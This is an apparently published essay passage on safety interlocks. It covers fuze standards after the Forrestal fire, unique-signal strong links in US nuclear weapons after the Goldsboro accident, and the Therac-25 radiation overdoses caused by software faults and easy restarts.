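The same rocket had a better solution to this problem in its fuze, the device that sets off the warhead. The fuze's safety mechanism kept the warhead from exploding when the Zuni hit the Skyhawk. MIL-STD-1316, the Department of Defense's standard for fuze safety, requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent accidental arming by itself. Different physical conditions must release them, and at least one of those conditions must occur after the munition starts moving during launch or after it leaves the launcher. Designers must avoid relying on conditions that the fuze might encounter before launch begins.

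In an artillery shell, the violent acceleration in the barrel releases one lock, and the spin from the barrel's grooves releases the other. Dropping the shell may jolt the first lock, but it will not spin the shell thousands of times a minute, as the second lock requires. The standard also requires a delay so that the fuze arms only at a safe distance from the people who fired it. It forbids fuzes that someone can arm by hand after assembly, so a sailor in a hurry cannot arm one early.

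The standard allows a fuze's safety system to fail no more than once in a million cases before the intended arming sequence begins. Two independent locks that each fail once in a thousand cases meet that limit, but a common cause that defeats both once in ten thousand cases would make the pair fail about a hundred times as often as the standard allows. If crews on Forrestal also pulled the pins early, the pressure to launch quickly was a common cause of this kind.

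MIL-STD-1316 would not have stopped the Zuni from firing, because it governs the warhead's fuze and the accident began in the motor. Another standard, MIL-STD-1901, covers the ignition of rocket and missile motors. Ignition is harder to safeguard than a fuze because a rocket does not accelerate until its motor is burning, so acceleration cannot unlock it. The designer of a rocket carried by an aircraft has to use a sign that the aircraft itself has launched, such as the weight coming off its wheels or a high airspeed. Either sign can appear without a launch. An aircraft on maintenance jacks has no weight on its wheels, and wind over a carrier's deck can register as airspeed, so an airspeed lock would need a threshold well above that wind. Nuclear weapons go further and use strong links, which are switches that block firing energy until they receive a particular engineered signal.

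Locks in the firing circuit also don't prevent heat from setting off a weapon. In January 1969, hot exhaust from a badly placed aircraft starter set off another Zuni on the carrier USS Enterprise, and 28 people died. By then the Navy had created a board to review the explosive safety of its weapons. Cox lists the board among the major changes that followed the Forrestal fire.

### Asking software to check the interlocks

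In modern weapons, a computer often does such checks. The *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010), a Department of Defense guide, lists generic software requirements for them. When people have removed, disabled or bypassed interlocks for tests or training, the restoration must be "verified by the software" before normal operation can resume. Until then, where applicable, a display must show the operator or test conductor the status of the interlocks. A related requirement is that the design must make it impossible for safety pins and handles removed for maintenance to be left overridden by mistake once the system is back in use.

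Read literally, the restoration rule would not have helped Forrestal. It applies at the end of a test or training session, but the deck crew were preparing for a real mission, for which someone has to remove the barriers. Their mistake was removing them too soon, and the rule does not cover when or where to remove them.

A broader version might have done more. In it, a computer in the Phantom would have kept the generators disconnected until it had confirmed that the pigtail was loose and the pin was in. An extra pair of contacts that touch only when the pigtail is fully plugged in could easily detect the connection. But according to In Compliance Magazine, Bangert already knew that the pigtails were connected. He needed to know whether the pin was protecting him. A computer that read the switch under the pin would have relied on the part that Russell found defective, and it might have indicated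 a safe circuit while the switch was shorted.

The computer would also need the aircraft's location. Without it, the computer could not distinguish rockets armed among the parked aircraft from rockets armed at the catapult. The location could come from a contact in the fitting that holds the aircraft to the catapult, but not from a box on a screen, which a crewman could tick anywhere. MIL-STD-882E makes a similar distinction in grading software, requiring the most rigorous work where a program controls hazardous equipment and no independent safety mechanism can intervene before an accident.

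The handbook also requires systems to remain in a safe state while power comes on and while it fluctuates, which relates more closely to the electrical cause. An engineer could have tested the Phantom for this by plugging in the pigtail, putting a meter in place of the rocket and switching power from the cart to the generators. After the fire, Massey's investigators reproduced the surge on other Phantoms in much this way.

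## Nuclear weapons: switches that lock after one wrong signal

The Zuni's fuze could stay safe until it sensed the forces of launch, because handling on a flight deck does not reproduce them. Designers have no similar sign for a bomb, which falls in the same way whether the crew has released it or the aircraft has broken up around it. On 24 January 1961, a bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina.

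The B-52 was on airborne alert, which kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. Its right wing failed, and two four-megaton Mark 39 bombs came free. Sandia, the American laboratory responsible for the arming, firing and safety systems of nuclear weapons, later examined the parts. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), which summarises Sandia's report, the aircraft's break-up pulled the lanyards fitted to remove the bombs' safing pins, and the pins came out. A programme to remove the lanyards was already under way.

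One bomb's parachute opened, and its thermal battery and several other devices came on. Fuller versions of the Sandia reports, which the National Security Archive (2022) published, show that this bomb went through its normal arming sequence except that its arm/safe switch was on "safe". It landed almost intact. The other bomb's parachute stayed closed, so the timer never started the high-voltage battery, and the bomb broke apart when it hit the ground. The impact turned the indicator drum of its arm/safe switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts, which had to be intact for the bomb to detonate.

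The break-up damaged or operated three of the first bomb's four safety mechanisms, which left a single low-voltage switch. That switch did what its designers intended, so the accident can be read as a success. But Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said a few years later that the country had avoided a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance". Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, agreed in a 1969 memo quoted by Weaver in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. Jones also wrote that the bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*.

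Jones had the stronger argument, because the switch was also unreliable. He found several cases of aircraft flying with it in the armed position after a short circuit or a mistake. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, counts 25 switches of this type, which engineers called ready/safe switches, that operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981.

### What an accident can imitate

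Accidents can produce a false arming signal by imitating flight or by supplying electricity. As Donnell points out, an accidental drop and a deliberate one create essentially the same environment, so a sensor that waits for acceleration or a change in air pressure will respond to both. Many of the ready/safe switches had small motors that ran on the aircraft's 28-volt supply, so a damaged wire touching the wrong terminal had the same effect as a crew member flipping the arming switch in the cockpit. According to *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998), insulation and circuit boards become unpredictable in a fire, and 28 volts can then reach a safety device relatively easily.

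Engineers in the 1950s had considered fires and crashes, but they assumed that the damage would make the weapon safe. They expected that a short circuit to ground would disable it, and that soldered joints would melt and break the circuit. They used these assumptions to build elaborate fault trees, which are diagrams for calculating how combinations of failures could lead to a detonation. Plummer and Greenwood call this a fatal flaw because some of the assumptions had no technical basis. A short circuit might cause further damage instead of disabling the weapon.

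In the late 1960s a new safety department at Sandia began testing how real components behaved in such conditions. Circuit boards melted and shorted to other parts of the circuit, wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched, and impacts or stray signals forced switches closed. The engineers displayed the remains in what they called the "burned board room". Some defence officials who later saw a briefing based on this hardware were furious and took it as an attack on their management of the stockpile, according to a history by the former Sandia official William Stevens that the National Security Archive obtained.

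In 1968 Carl Walske, the assistant to the Secretary of Defense for atomic energy, limited the probability that a malfunction would set off a nuclear explosion before the arming process began. The limit was one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million per accident. Nobody could show from experience that weapons met these limits. American weapons were in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980 without even a partial nuclear detonation, but that record is statistically compatible with a risk of about 9 percent per accident. Even this calculation overstates the evidence for safety, because in many of the early accidents the nuclear material was not in the weapon.

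### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Keeping the nuclear material separate from the rest of the weapon had been a very effective safeguard. Crews normally inserted the capsule containing it shortly before use. When a bomber crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, its bomb could not have produced a nuclear explosion because the capsule was not inside. From the late 1950s, designers sealed the material inside to make weapons ready at once, so they needed another way to keep a complete weapon from firing.

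Sandia's approach is based on three principles. The first is isolation, in which a barrier surrounds the parts needed for a nuclear detonation and keeps out any energy that could start one. Since a barrier with no opening would also prevent intended use, designers build in a switch, called the strong link.

The second principle, incompatibility, requires that the signal operating the switch be unlike anything an accident is likely to produce, which rules out a steady 28 volts. The third, inoperability, deals with accidents severe enough to destroy the barrier. Designers include a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early and permanently. It is often the capacitor that stores electrical energy for the detonators. In Donnell's example, the capacitor fails at 300°F and the strong link at 1,100°F, so a fire disables the weapon well before it opens the barrier. The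 two parts should sit close together, or a fire could heat one much faster than the other. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that the earliest designs did not always achieve this.

Weapons generally have two strong links in series, with different mechanisms operated by different signals. As with the two locks in a fuze, a failure rate of one in a thousand for each safety subsystem meets Walske's limit only if the failures are independent. At Goldsboro they were not, because one event defeated three mechanisms. Weaver warns that independence becomes harder to achieve as designs grow more complex.

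The two strong links may also depend on different evidence. One responds to a signal that a person sends to show intent, and the other to a signal that the weapon generates or releases when its sensors detect the expected flight. An accidental fall might trigger the weapon's signal, but it does not supply the signal of intent.

Only half the weapons in the American stockpile had these features in 1990, more than two decades after engineers first recommended them. The armed services had long worried that every added safety device was another part that could fail when they needed the weapon. When Sandia's engineers proposed "goofproofers", sensors that would keep a missile's warhead from arming before launch, Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

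### Inside a strong link

A strong link has four parts. The driver, a motor or a set of solenoids, turns electrical pulses into movement. The pattern discriminator checks whether the movements come in the right order. If they do, it moves the energy control element, which opens a path through the barrier. In some designs this element is a set of electrical contacts, and in others a piece of magnetic material that lets energy pass between the two halves of a transformer. A status monitor reports the switch's position.

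Ordinary current can easily run the driver, so safety depends on the discriminator between the driver and the energy control element. The discriminator is mechanical, and in a typical design steel teeth represent the pattern. Sandia uses mechanical parts because their behaviour in an accident is highly predictable, according to Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks*. The electrical strong link in the W76-1, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, has 250 pieces, and people assemble the parts by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers.

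The pattern is called the unique signal. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1992) describes it as a route through a maze with two possible directions at each step. Each choice is an event of type A or type B. A correct event moves the discriminator forward one step, and an incorrect one leads to a dead end. The discriminator cannot move backwards, so a single mistake locks the switch in its safe state.

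An invented pattern of three events, A, B, B, shows the principle:

```
start ---A---> step 1 ---B---> step 2 ---B---> enabled
  |              |               |
  B              A               A
  |              |               |
  v              v               v
locked         locked          locked
```

Only one of the eight possible sequences of three events enables the switch. If a fault produced A and B with equal probability, it would lock the switch at the first step half the time and enable it one time in eight.

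In factory-machine terms, a strong link starts locked out, and the complete unique signal is the reset. The signal permits later arming and firing steps but does not carry them out. A wrong event is a trip, and it causes a second lockout that is harder to clear than the first because even the correct signal no longer works.

The individual events need no protection. An A event might be a short pulse and a B event a long one, or they might be a push and a pull on a stiff cable. A damaged weapon could easily produce either one, so safety depends entirely on how unlikely it is to produce all the events in the right order.

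### A pattern that faults are unlikely to produce

A real single-try switch uses 24 events. If a fault generated each event like a fair coin toss, the chance of any particular pattern would be 1 in 2²⁴, or about one in 16.8 million. But the layout of a cable or circuit board makes some faults more likely than others, and nobody can know in advance which biases a crash or fire will produce. Spray and Cooper call these biases "unknown and unknowable", and stress that this does not make them random.

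If a damaged circuit produces As and Bs at random with equal probability, a pattern of 23 As followed by one B is as unlikely as any other pattern of the same length. But if the circuit produces an A 23 times out of 24, the chance of generating that pattern rises to about one in 64. A pattern with twelve of each is most likely to be generated when A and B are equally probable, and any simple bias towards one or the other makes it less likely. The designers therefore do not have to predict the bias.

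Equal numbers are not sufficient. A strict alternation of A and B also has twelve of each, but a live wire swinging between two terminals could produce it every time. Designers therefore balance the pairs as well, so that A follows A about as often as B does, and likewise after B. Twenty-four events contain 23 consecutive pairs, and the most even division is six, six, six and five. Spray and Cooper give a formula for the worst case when each event depends only on the one before it. For this division it gives:

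```
(6/12)^6 × (6/12)^6 × (5/11)^5 × (6/11)^6 ≈ 1 in 8 million
```

The formula leaves out the first event, which would roughly halve the result. For the alternating pattern it gives a probability of one.

Each event a fault produces could still depend on a longer run of earlier events, as when a damaged circuit repeats a cycle of four. The remaining rules are based more on engineering experience than on proof. A pattern should have no more than four identical events in a row, little repetition, and no regular period or symmetry. It should also have as little as possible in common with the patterns of other strong links, because a fault that produced one pattern could otherwise produce part of another.

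The choice of 24 events also involved judgement. Each safety subsystem as a whole could fail no more than once in 1,000 to 10,000 cases, and Sandia wanted the unique signal to contribute almost nothing to that risk. It allowed for undiscovered weaknesses that might make a pattern 100 or 1,000 times more likely to be produced. With the larger allowance, the chance rises from one in 16.8 million to roughly one in 17,000, which is still within the limit.

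Tests and training use a deliberately regular pattern instead of the real one, because a complex system might store a signal during an exercise and still contain it when someone connects a live weapon. A stored test pattern would not enable the strong link.

### One try or many

Most strong links allow only a single try, whatever is wrong in the circuit. After a wrong event, further inputs neither advance the mechanism nor return it to the start, and nobody can reset it remotely.

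Sandia developed a multiple-try switch for delivery systems that needed a way to reverse the process after the crew had committed the weapon. This type accepts a third event, "Reset", which returns the mechanism to its initial safe position even after a wrong event has locked it. One such switch, the MC2969, used a pattern of 47 events.

The Reset event is convenient for the crew, but it reaches the switch through the same channel as A and B. A fault that can generate A and B might also generate a Reset, which would allow another try. The reset is software-only, and nothing checks that the fault has gone. Spray and Cooper conclude that the safety of a multiple-try switch "can only be delay, not prevention".

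The pattern therefore has to be improbable enough to withstand every attempt a fault could make before someone discovers it. Sandia expressed the requirement as follows:

```
allowed probability per try =
    target probability × (time per try ÷ duration of the abnormal condition)
```

The time per try is the shortest credible time in which the switch could accept a Reset and a complete pattern. Sandia set the duration at 30 days. It considered an electrical fault that was already present when the crew loaded the weapon and that operated the switch as fast as possible, and it wanted the risk to remain remote without restricting how the services used the weapon.

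An idealised calculation shows what the extra events achieve. Suppose a try takes 0.3 seconds, a figure assumed here for illustration. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, enough for 8.64 million tries. The MC2969's pattern is 23 events longer than that of a single-try switch, and 23 tosses of a fair coin reduce the chance of success by a factor of 2²³, or about 8.4 million. The longer pattern almost exactly offsets the additional tries:

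| | Single-try, 24 events | Multiple-try, 47 events |
|---|---|---|
| After a wrong event | Locks, with no remote reset | Locks until a Reset event arrives |
| Chance of success per try | 1 in 16.8 million | 1 in 141 trillion |
| Tries during a 30-day fault | 1 | 8.64 million |
| Chance of success in 30 days | 1 in 16.8 million | 1 in 16.3 million |
| Chance of success in a year | 1 in 16.8 million | 1 in 1.3 million |

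The close match depends on the assumed 0.3 seconds and on treating a fault as a fair coin. Sandia also relied on engineering judgement, and Spray and Cooper say that the right length for a multiple-try pattern depends on the device and its use. But on the same assumptions, a resettable switch with only 24 events would have about a 40 percent chance of being enabled within 30 days, so a designer cannot simply add a Reset event to an existing switch.

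The last row of the table shows the difference between delay and prevention. The duration of the fault doesn't matter for a single-try switch, but for a multiple-try switch the risk keeps growing, and each doubling of the duration cancels the protection of one event. Designers can lengthen the pattern, but it is adequate only if someone finds the fault in time through inspection and maintenance. Spray and Cooper consider 30 days of continuous attempts a very conservative assumption.

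Spray and Cooper argue that a lucky success could do harm even if the fault's next pattern is wrong. A wrong pattern would normally lock the switch again, but enabling the strong link might change the circuit so that no further signals reach it. Designers had included similar logic to improve reliability, so that the switch would stay enabled when someone wanted it to.

The single-try switch also has a drawback, because one stray pulse can put a working weapon out of action until someone attends to it. A military commander may regard that as a serious failure. The argument for accepting this drawback is that wrongly locking a weapon makes it unavailable, which is much less serious than wrongly enabling one and losing a barrier against a nuclear explosion.

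For weapons carried by aircraft, designers partly avoided the choice. The crew's signal goes into a memory in the bomb, which passes it to a single-try strong link only after release. If the crew aborts the mission, a "resafe" command erases the memory, and the strong link has not moved. The crew can therefore change their minds without the switch having to allow a second try. However, the bomb now holds a copy of the correct pattern while it is still on the aircraft, so the memory becomes critical to safety.

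### One event at a time

Long cables, radio equipment and several computers may connect the crew to the strong link. Testing all of this equipment against every kind of crash and fire would be impractical, as would retesting it after each modification. A unique signal lets engineers leave most of it out of the accident analysis, provided that the equipment carries only one event at a time, stores no copy of the pattern and handles every event the same way.

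The first condition is meant to keep a single error from delivering the entire pattern. Software engineers would find it wasteful, because 24 choices between A and B fit into 24 bits, which a computer could send in a single message. But then one misdirected message, or one reading from the wrong place in memory, could deliver all 24. The chance of an accident would be the chance of one software error instead of the chance of 24 correct events in a row, and nobody can calculate the chance of a software error for a computer that is on fire. Spray and Cooper compare the channel to a telephone system that receives each part of a message in a separate call. A single misrouted call reveals only one part, and the system has no opportunity to rearrange the others.

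A stored copy of the correct pattern is dangerous for the same reason, and also because a computer could use it to discard wrong events before they reach the strong link. In an accident, a wrong event helps by locking the strong link. A filter that discards wrong events gives the fault more chances to produce the right ones, even though it appears to add protection.

Error correction can do similar damage. Digital systems often repair garbled messages, and it is harmless to interpret a garbled event as whichever of A or B it most resembles. But a table listing what each successive event should be would turn noise into the correct pattern. Spray and Cooper suggest testing for this kind of hidden knowledge by asking which parts of the channel would have to change if the pattern changed. Any such part contains information about the pattern.

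They recommend keeping the pattern on a separate object such as a plug, a card or a tape cassette. Until the crew insert the object into a reader, the rest of the system cannot produce the signal, however badly its computers malfunction. The first reset is therefore hardware-confirmed. The object must be clearly separate from the console, with a visible seal or similar feature to show whether anyone has inserted it.

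Some consoles used a keyboard instead. For the MC2969, the operator typed an abbreviated version of the pattern, and equipment further along expanded it into 47 events. Spray and Cooper object that this equipment must contain information about the pattern, and that it cannot generate most of the wrong sequences that would lock the switch. Typing each event individually would avoid the problem, but few people could do it reliably under pressure. They conclude that a keyboard cannot meet both safety requirements and the operator's needs.

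Like the connected pigtail on Forrestal, the physical object shows that somebody has carried out a step, but not that the time or place is right. The unique signal adds protection if the equipment beyond the reader malfunctions.

### A pattern that need not be secret

Unlike the combination of a safe, the pattern of a strong link's unique signal is usually unclassified and fixed, so the common comparison with a combination lock is misleading in that respect. Secrecy would add nothing to the signal's purpose, because publishing the pattern does not make a short circuit more likely to produce it. Spray and Cooper say the seals on the crew's console are there for the "friendly fiddler", not for a determined adversary.

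The unique signal therefore protects against accidents but not against impostors, because the discriminator responds to the order of the events, whoever sends them. Encryption may be necessary to secure the channel, but it does not make an accidental detonation less likely. Spray and Cooper allow it only if each encrypted block contains a single event.

Protection against unauthorised people developed separately. In October 1961 a Sandia report considered deliberate misuse as well as accidents, partly because the United States was about to train allied forces to use American weapons deployed in their countries. According to the National Security Archive, the report recommended coded controls and a rule that no one should have access to a weapon alone. Engineers developed permissive action links, first called prescribed permission links, to prevent unauthorised use of weapons deployed overseas.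 These links require a code, so they protect a weapon only while unauthorised people do not have the code.

Other controls required the agreement of a second person. Strategic Air Command's bombers had one switch for arming their bombs, but safety experts thought it was too easy to use. They added a readiness switch elsewhere in the cockpit, so that a second crew member had to confirm the intention to release a bomb. This protects against one person's mistake or malice, but not against a false order that both people have received.

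The Pershing II, an American missile deployed in Europe in the 1980s, shows how the two kinds of protection can be combined. Its crews practised with a computerised countdown that stopped one second before take-off. Stevens thought this could allow a deliberate unauthorised launch, and he formally dissented from the Army's plan. The solution was a device in the missile's first stage that needed a coded signal to operate, so preventing a launch no longer depended on the countdown program stopping in time.

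By 2012, concern had shifted from accidents to deliberate interference. Weaver reports that participants in a workshop on American nuclear weapons that year were generally not very worried about the safety of existing warheads, and were more concerned about cost, command and control, and security threats, including cyber attacks. By then, Sandia had adapted the one-try principle for a mechanical lock on computers. Writing in 2014, Weaver suggested that designers of command systems could borrow more from weapon safety, particularly features that fail safe, as long as these did not make it harder to send and verify legitimate orders.

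## Therac-25, 1985–1987: a radiation machine restarted with one key

Sandia's engineers kept the critical parts of a strong link mechanical because nobody could predict what damaged electronics would do. In the same period, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) moved safety checks from hardware into software when it designed the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25s at four clinics gave six patients massive overdoses. In at least three of these accidents, the machine stopped and the operator cleared the stop by pressing a single key.

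In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, a version of the account published in a 1995 book, that nobody officially investigated the accidents. Some of the evidence therefore comes from AECL's own descriptions of its software.

### Two beams and a turntable

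The Therac-25 treated tumours near the surface of the body with a high-energy electron beam. For deeper tumours, it fired the beam at a target to produce X-rays. The X-ray mode needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because the X-rays passed through a cone-shaped flattener that made them uniform but absorbed much of their energy.

A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path:

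| Turntable position | Equipment in the path | Beam that should arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Electron | Magnets to spread the beam, and an ion chamber to measure the dose | Weak electron beam |
| X-ray | Target, flattener and another ion chamber | Electron beam about 100 times as strong |
| Field light | A mirror, which lets the operator aim with ordinary light; no ion chamber | None |

The main danger was that the strong beam would come on without the target and flattener in place. Three microswitches on the turntable reported its position to the computer, which also controlled the turntable's movement.

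AECL had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with the French company CGR. Both were based on accelerators that clinics had already used without computers, and both kept the original hardware interlocks. The computers only made the machines more convenient to use. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and decided not to duplicate all of those interlocks. In its 1983 safety analysis, the company left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. Leveson and Turner found that the company had also put the probability of "Computer selects wrong energy" at one in 100 billion without justifying the figure.

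### Treatment pause and treatment suspend

When the Therac-25 detected a fault, it could stop in two ways. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to completely reset the machine before restarting. After a "treatment pause", the operator could press P, for "proceed", and treatment resumed with the previous settings. The software allowed this up to five times before it suspended treatment automatically.

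The P key therefore combined the reset and the restart, which ISO 13849-1 separates on factory machines. The operator didn't have to enter the treatment room, look at the turntable or re-enter the prescription. The only condition on repeated use was the limit of five attempts, which did not establish whether the fault had gone.

The messages on the console gave the operator little reason to hesitate. Some were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain the numbers. According to *Medical Devices*, AECL had expected to use the messages only during its own development.

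Stops were also very common. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, cites a therapist whose clinic had an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, most of which were unrelated to patient safety. Her instructors had told her that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms", and she understood from this that an overdose was virtually impossible.

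Operators can develop this kind of habituation without being careless. They had good evidence that pressing P was harmless, since it had been harmless on nearly every previous occasion. But a dangerous stop could produce the same display as a trivial one, so experience with trivial stops could not help them recognise a dangerous one. In the article *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) recommends that actions leading to a safe state be easy and actions that can lead to an unsafe state be hard. The Therac-25 did not meet the second condition, because operators could resume treatment after a dangerous stop by pressing a single key.

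### Hamilton: five attempts at one treatment

On 26 July 1985, a 40-year-old woman came to the Ontario Cancer Foundation's clinic in Hamilton for her 24th treatment for cervical cancer. The operator turned on the beam, and the machine shut down after five seconds. The console showed a pause and no dose, so the operator followed standard procedure and pressed P.

| Attempt | Operator's action | Result on the console |
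|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turns on the beam | "H-tilt" error, no dose, treatment pause |
| 2 | Presses P | Same shutdown, no dose |
| 3 | Presses P | Same shutdown, no dose |
| 4 | Presses P | Same shutdown, no dose |
| 5 | Presses P | Same shutdown, no dose; after this fifth pause, treatment suspend |

In this account, the operator pressed P four times. The software supposedly allowed five presses, so the limit may have counted pauses instead. A hospital technician then examined the machine and, as had happened before, found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day.

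The woman described an "electric tingling shock" in her hip. Three days later she returned with burning, pain and swelling, and the clinic took the machine out of service. She died of her cancer that November, but according to the autopsy, she would have needed a total hip replacement because of the radiation had she lived. An AECL technician estimated that she had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). A typical single treatment is about 200.

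Nobody knows how the dose was divided among the five attempts. If each delivered an equal share, she received roughly 2,600 to 3,400 rads per attempt, equivalent to at least 13 ordinary treatments, and four-fifths of the total dose followed presses of the P key. A suspend after the first attempt would have given the staff a chance to stop there. It would not necessarily have revealed the fault, since the technician found nothing after the fifth.

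AECL could not reproduce the malfunction and suspected that a microswitch had failed briefly. Its engineers found that one faulty switch signal could make the turntable's position ambiguous, and that a locking plunger could extend when the turntable was well out of place. While they worked on these weaknesses, AECL told users to check by eye that the turntable equipment was correctly aligned. AECL withdrew this physical confirmation after modifying the switches and the software that read them, and claimed that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. Yet it told the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be firm about the cause.

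In November 1985 the Canadian Radiation Protection Bureau also asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend treatment, which would have removed the option of pressing P. AECL instead reduced the maximum number of retries from five to three. The bureau and a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a device independent of the computer to verify the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one at that time.

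### Tyler: an edit made too quickly

On 21 March 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler was preparing to treat a man's back with electrons. She typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e". The other entries were correct, so she pressed the return key several times to keep them. AECL had added this shortcut after operators complained that entering the treatment settings took too long. The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready, and she turned it on.

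The machine stopped with "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause. The console showed it had delivered only 6 of the 202 units of radiation the operator had requested, so she pressed P to resume treatment. The patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back and was getting up to find help when the second exposure hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video display was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The patient died five months later from complications of the overdose.

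AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine without reproducing the malfunction, and one reportedly said it could not overdose a patient. The clinic began using it again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator to repeat what she had done. They found that the fault appeared only when someone edited the entries quickly.

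The software ran several tasks at once, and their results depended on which finished first, a problem called a race condition. One task set the beam for the selected mode and then adjusted the magnets that steered it, which took about eight seconds. The task was supposed to check for edits throughout this time, but a coding error made it stop checking after the first part of the wait. Another task moved the turntable and did respond to the edit.

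| Operator's action | Beam settings | Turntable |
|---|---|---|
| Enters X-ray mode and reaches the bottom of the screen | X-ray | X-ray position |
| Changes the mode to electron and returns to the bottom within about eight seconds | Still X-ray | Electron position |
| Turns on the beam | X-ray | Electron position |

The turntable was therefore in the position the operator wanted, but the beam was far too strong for that position. The software apparently did not check that the beam strength matched the turntable position. Rereading the screen would not have shown the operator the mismatch, because the screen correctly displayed the edited mode.

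The dose display was wrong for a different reason. The intense beam overwhelmed the ion chambers, which then indicated a low dose. The overdose therefore looked like an interrupted treatment, to which operators normally responded by pressing P. Based on later simulations, the first Tyler patient may have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across. These figures are uncertain. When different clinics reproduced the fault, the dose varied enormously because the software started the beam at very different pulse rates on different machines.

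*NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) reproduces the race condition in a simplified mathematical model of the operator, terminal, turntable and beam. In the model, the machine is safe when the operator follows the normal sequence or presses enter repeatedly, but unsafe when the operator selects the mode again. This helps explain why the clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident.

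### Yakima: a counter that returned to zero

By January 1987, AECL had proposed corrections for the Tyler fault but had not yet installed them. On 17 January, a patient at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State was due to receive 86 rads, including two small exposures to check his position on film. After those exposures, the operator turned the turntable to the field-light position to make a final adjustment, then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable to the treatment position.

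The console indicated that the beam was ready, and the operator turned it on. The machine paused after five or six seconds with no dose registered, and he pressed P. It paused again with the message "flatness". The patient reported a burning feeling in his chest, but the console showed only the 7 rads from the film exposures. AECL's preliminary measurements suggested that each attempt had delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications related to the overdose.

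The cause was a number that the software used to decide whether to check the turntable. The software ran the check unless the number was zero, which meant that everything was consistent. While the machine was getting ready, a routine ran several hundred times and added one to the number on each pass.

The number occupied one byte of memory, which can hold values only from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 returned it to zero:

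```
Value of the number    253      254      255       0        1
Turntable check        runs     runs     runs   skipped    runs
```

If the operator gave the "set" command exactly when the number was zero, the software skipped the check and recorded no fault, although the turntable was still in the field-light position. The full 25-million-volt beam then came on with no target in its path. The software started its tasks every tenth of a second. If the routine ran once in each cycle, the number was zero for only a tenth of a second about every 26 seconds, so testers could easily miss the fault.

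The fail-safe gate switch requires an active signal to indicate "closed". In the Therac-25, by contrast, an arithmetic overflow produced the value that meant "safe". AECL's correction was to have the routine set the number to a fixed nonzero value on every pass instead of adding to it.

The two known faults also required different physical checks. At Yakima, an independent reading of the turntable's position would have shown that it was wrong. At Tyler, the same reading would have shown the turntable in the electron position, which matched the prescription. Detecting that fault required comparing the turntable's position with the beam or measuring the radiation directly.

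An FDA official thought the Yakima fault had probably caused the Hamilton overdose too. That would fit the console's display of "no dose", since no ion chamber is in the beam's path in the field-light position. But Leveson and Turner treat the link as speculation, and say that nobody can determine which software errors, if any, caused the 1985 accidents at Hamilton, Yakima and a clinic in Marietta, Georgia.

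### Blown fuses on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's radiation therapy centre, wondered whether the older Therac-20 had the same fault. His centre trained students on one. Whenever a new class began, fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem stopped for months.

Borger found that new students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Certain sequences of edits blew the fuses, and he traced the failures to the same bug that had caused the Tyler overdoses. AECL had reused software from the Therac-20 in the Therac-25, apparently without its quality assurance manager knowing. On the Therac-20, however, separate protective circuits monitored the electron beam and kept it from turning on, so the bug blew fuses at the centre but injured nobody.

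This is unusually good evidence for hardware interlocks, because a very similar software error occurred on two different machines. The machines also differed in other ways, but the protective circuits directly explain the difference in outcome. They also made a mistaken restart much less serious, because someone who replaced a fuse without finding the cause would, at worst, blow another one.

The same protection also hid the error. Staff had dealt with blown fuses since the centre acquired the machine but had not connected them to the software, much as operators elsewhere had grown used to pressing P. Because no one was injured, the software could look safer than it was. Leveson uses the case to argue that software is safe or unsafe only in combination with the equipment it controls. A company that removes an interlock therefore needs to know how often it has operated and why.

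### Making the reset harder and the beam safer

AECL first responded to the Tyler fault by preventing operators from editing prescriptions. In April 1986 it sent clinics a letter telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and fix the switch underneath in the open position with electrical tape or other insulating material. An operator who made a mistake would then have to use the reset command and enter the whole prescription again. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or its dangers, or explain why the key should be disabled.

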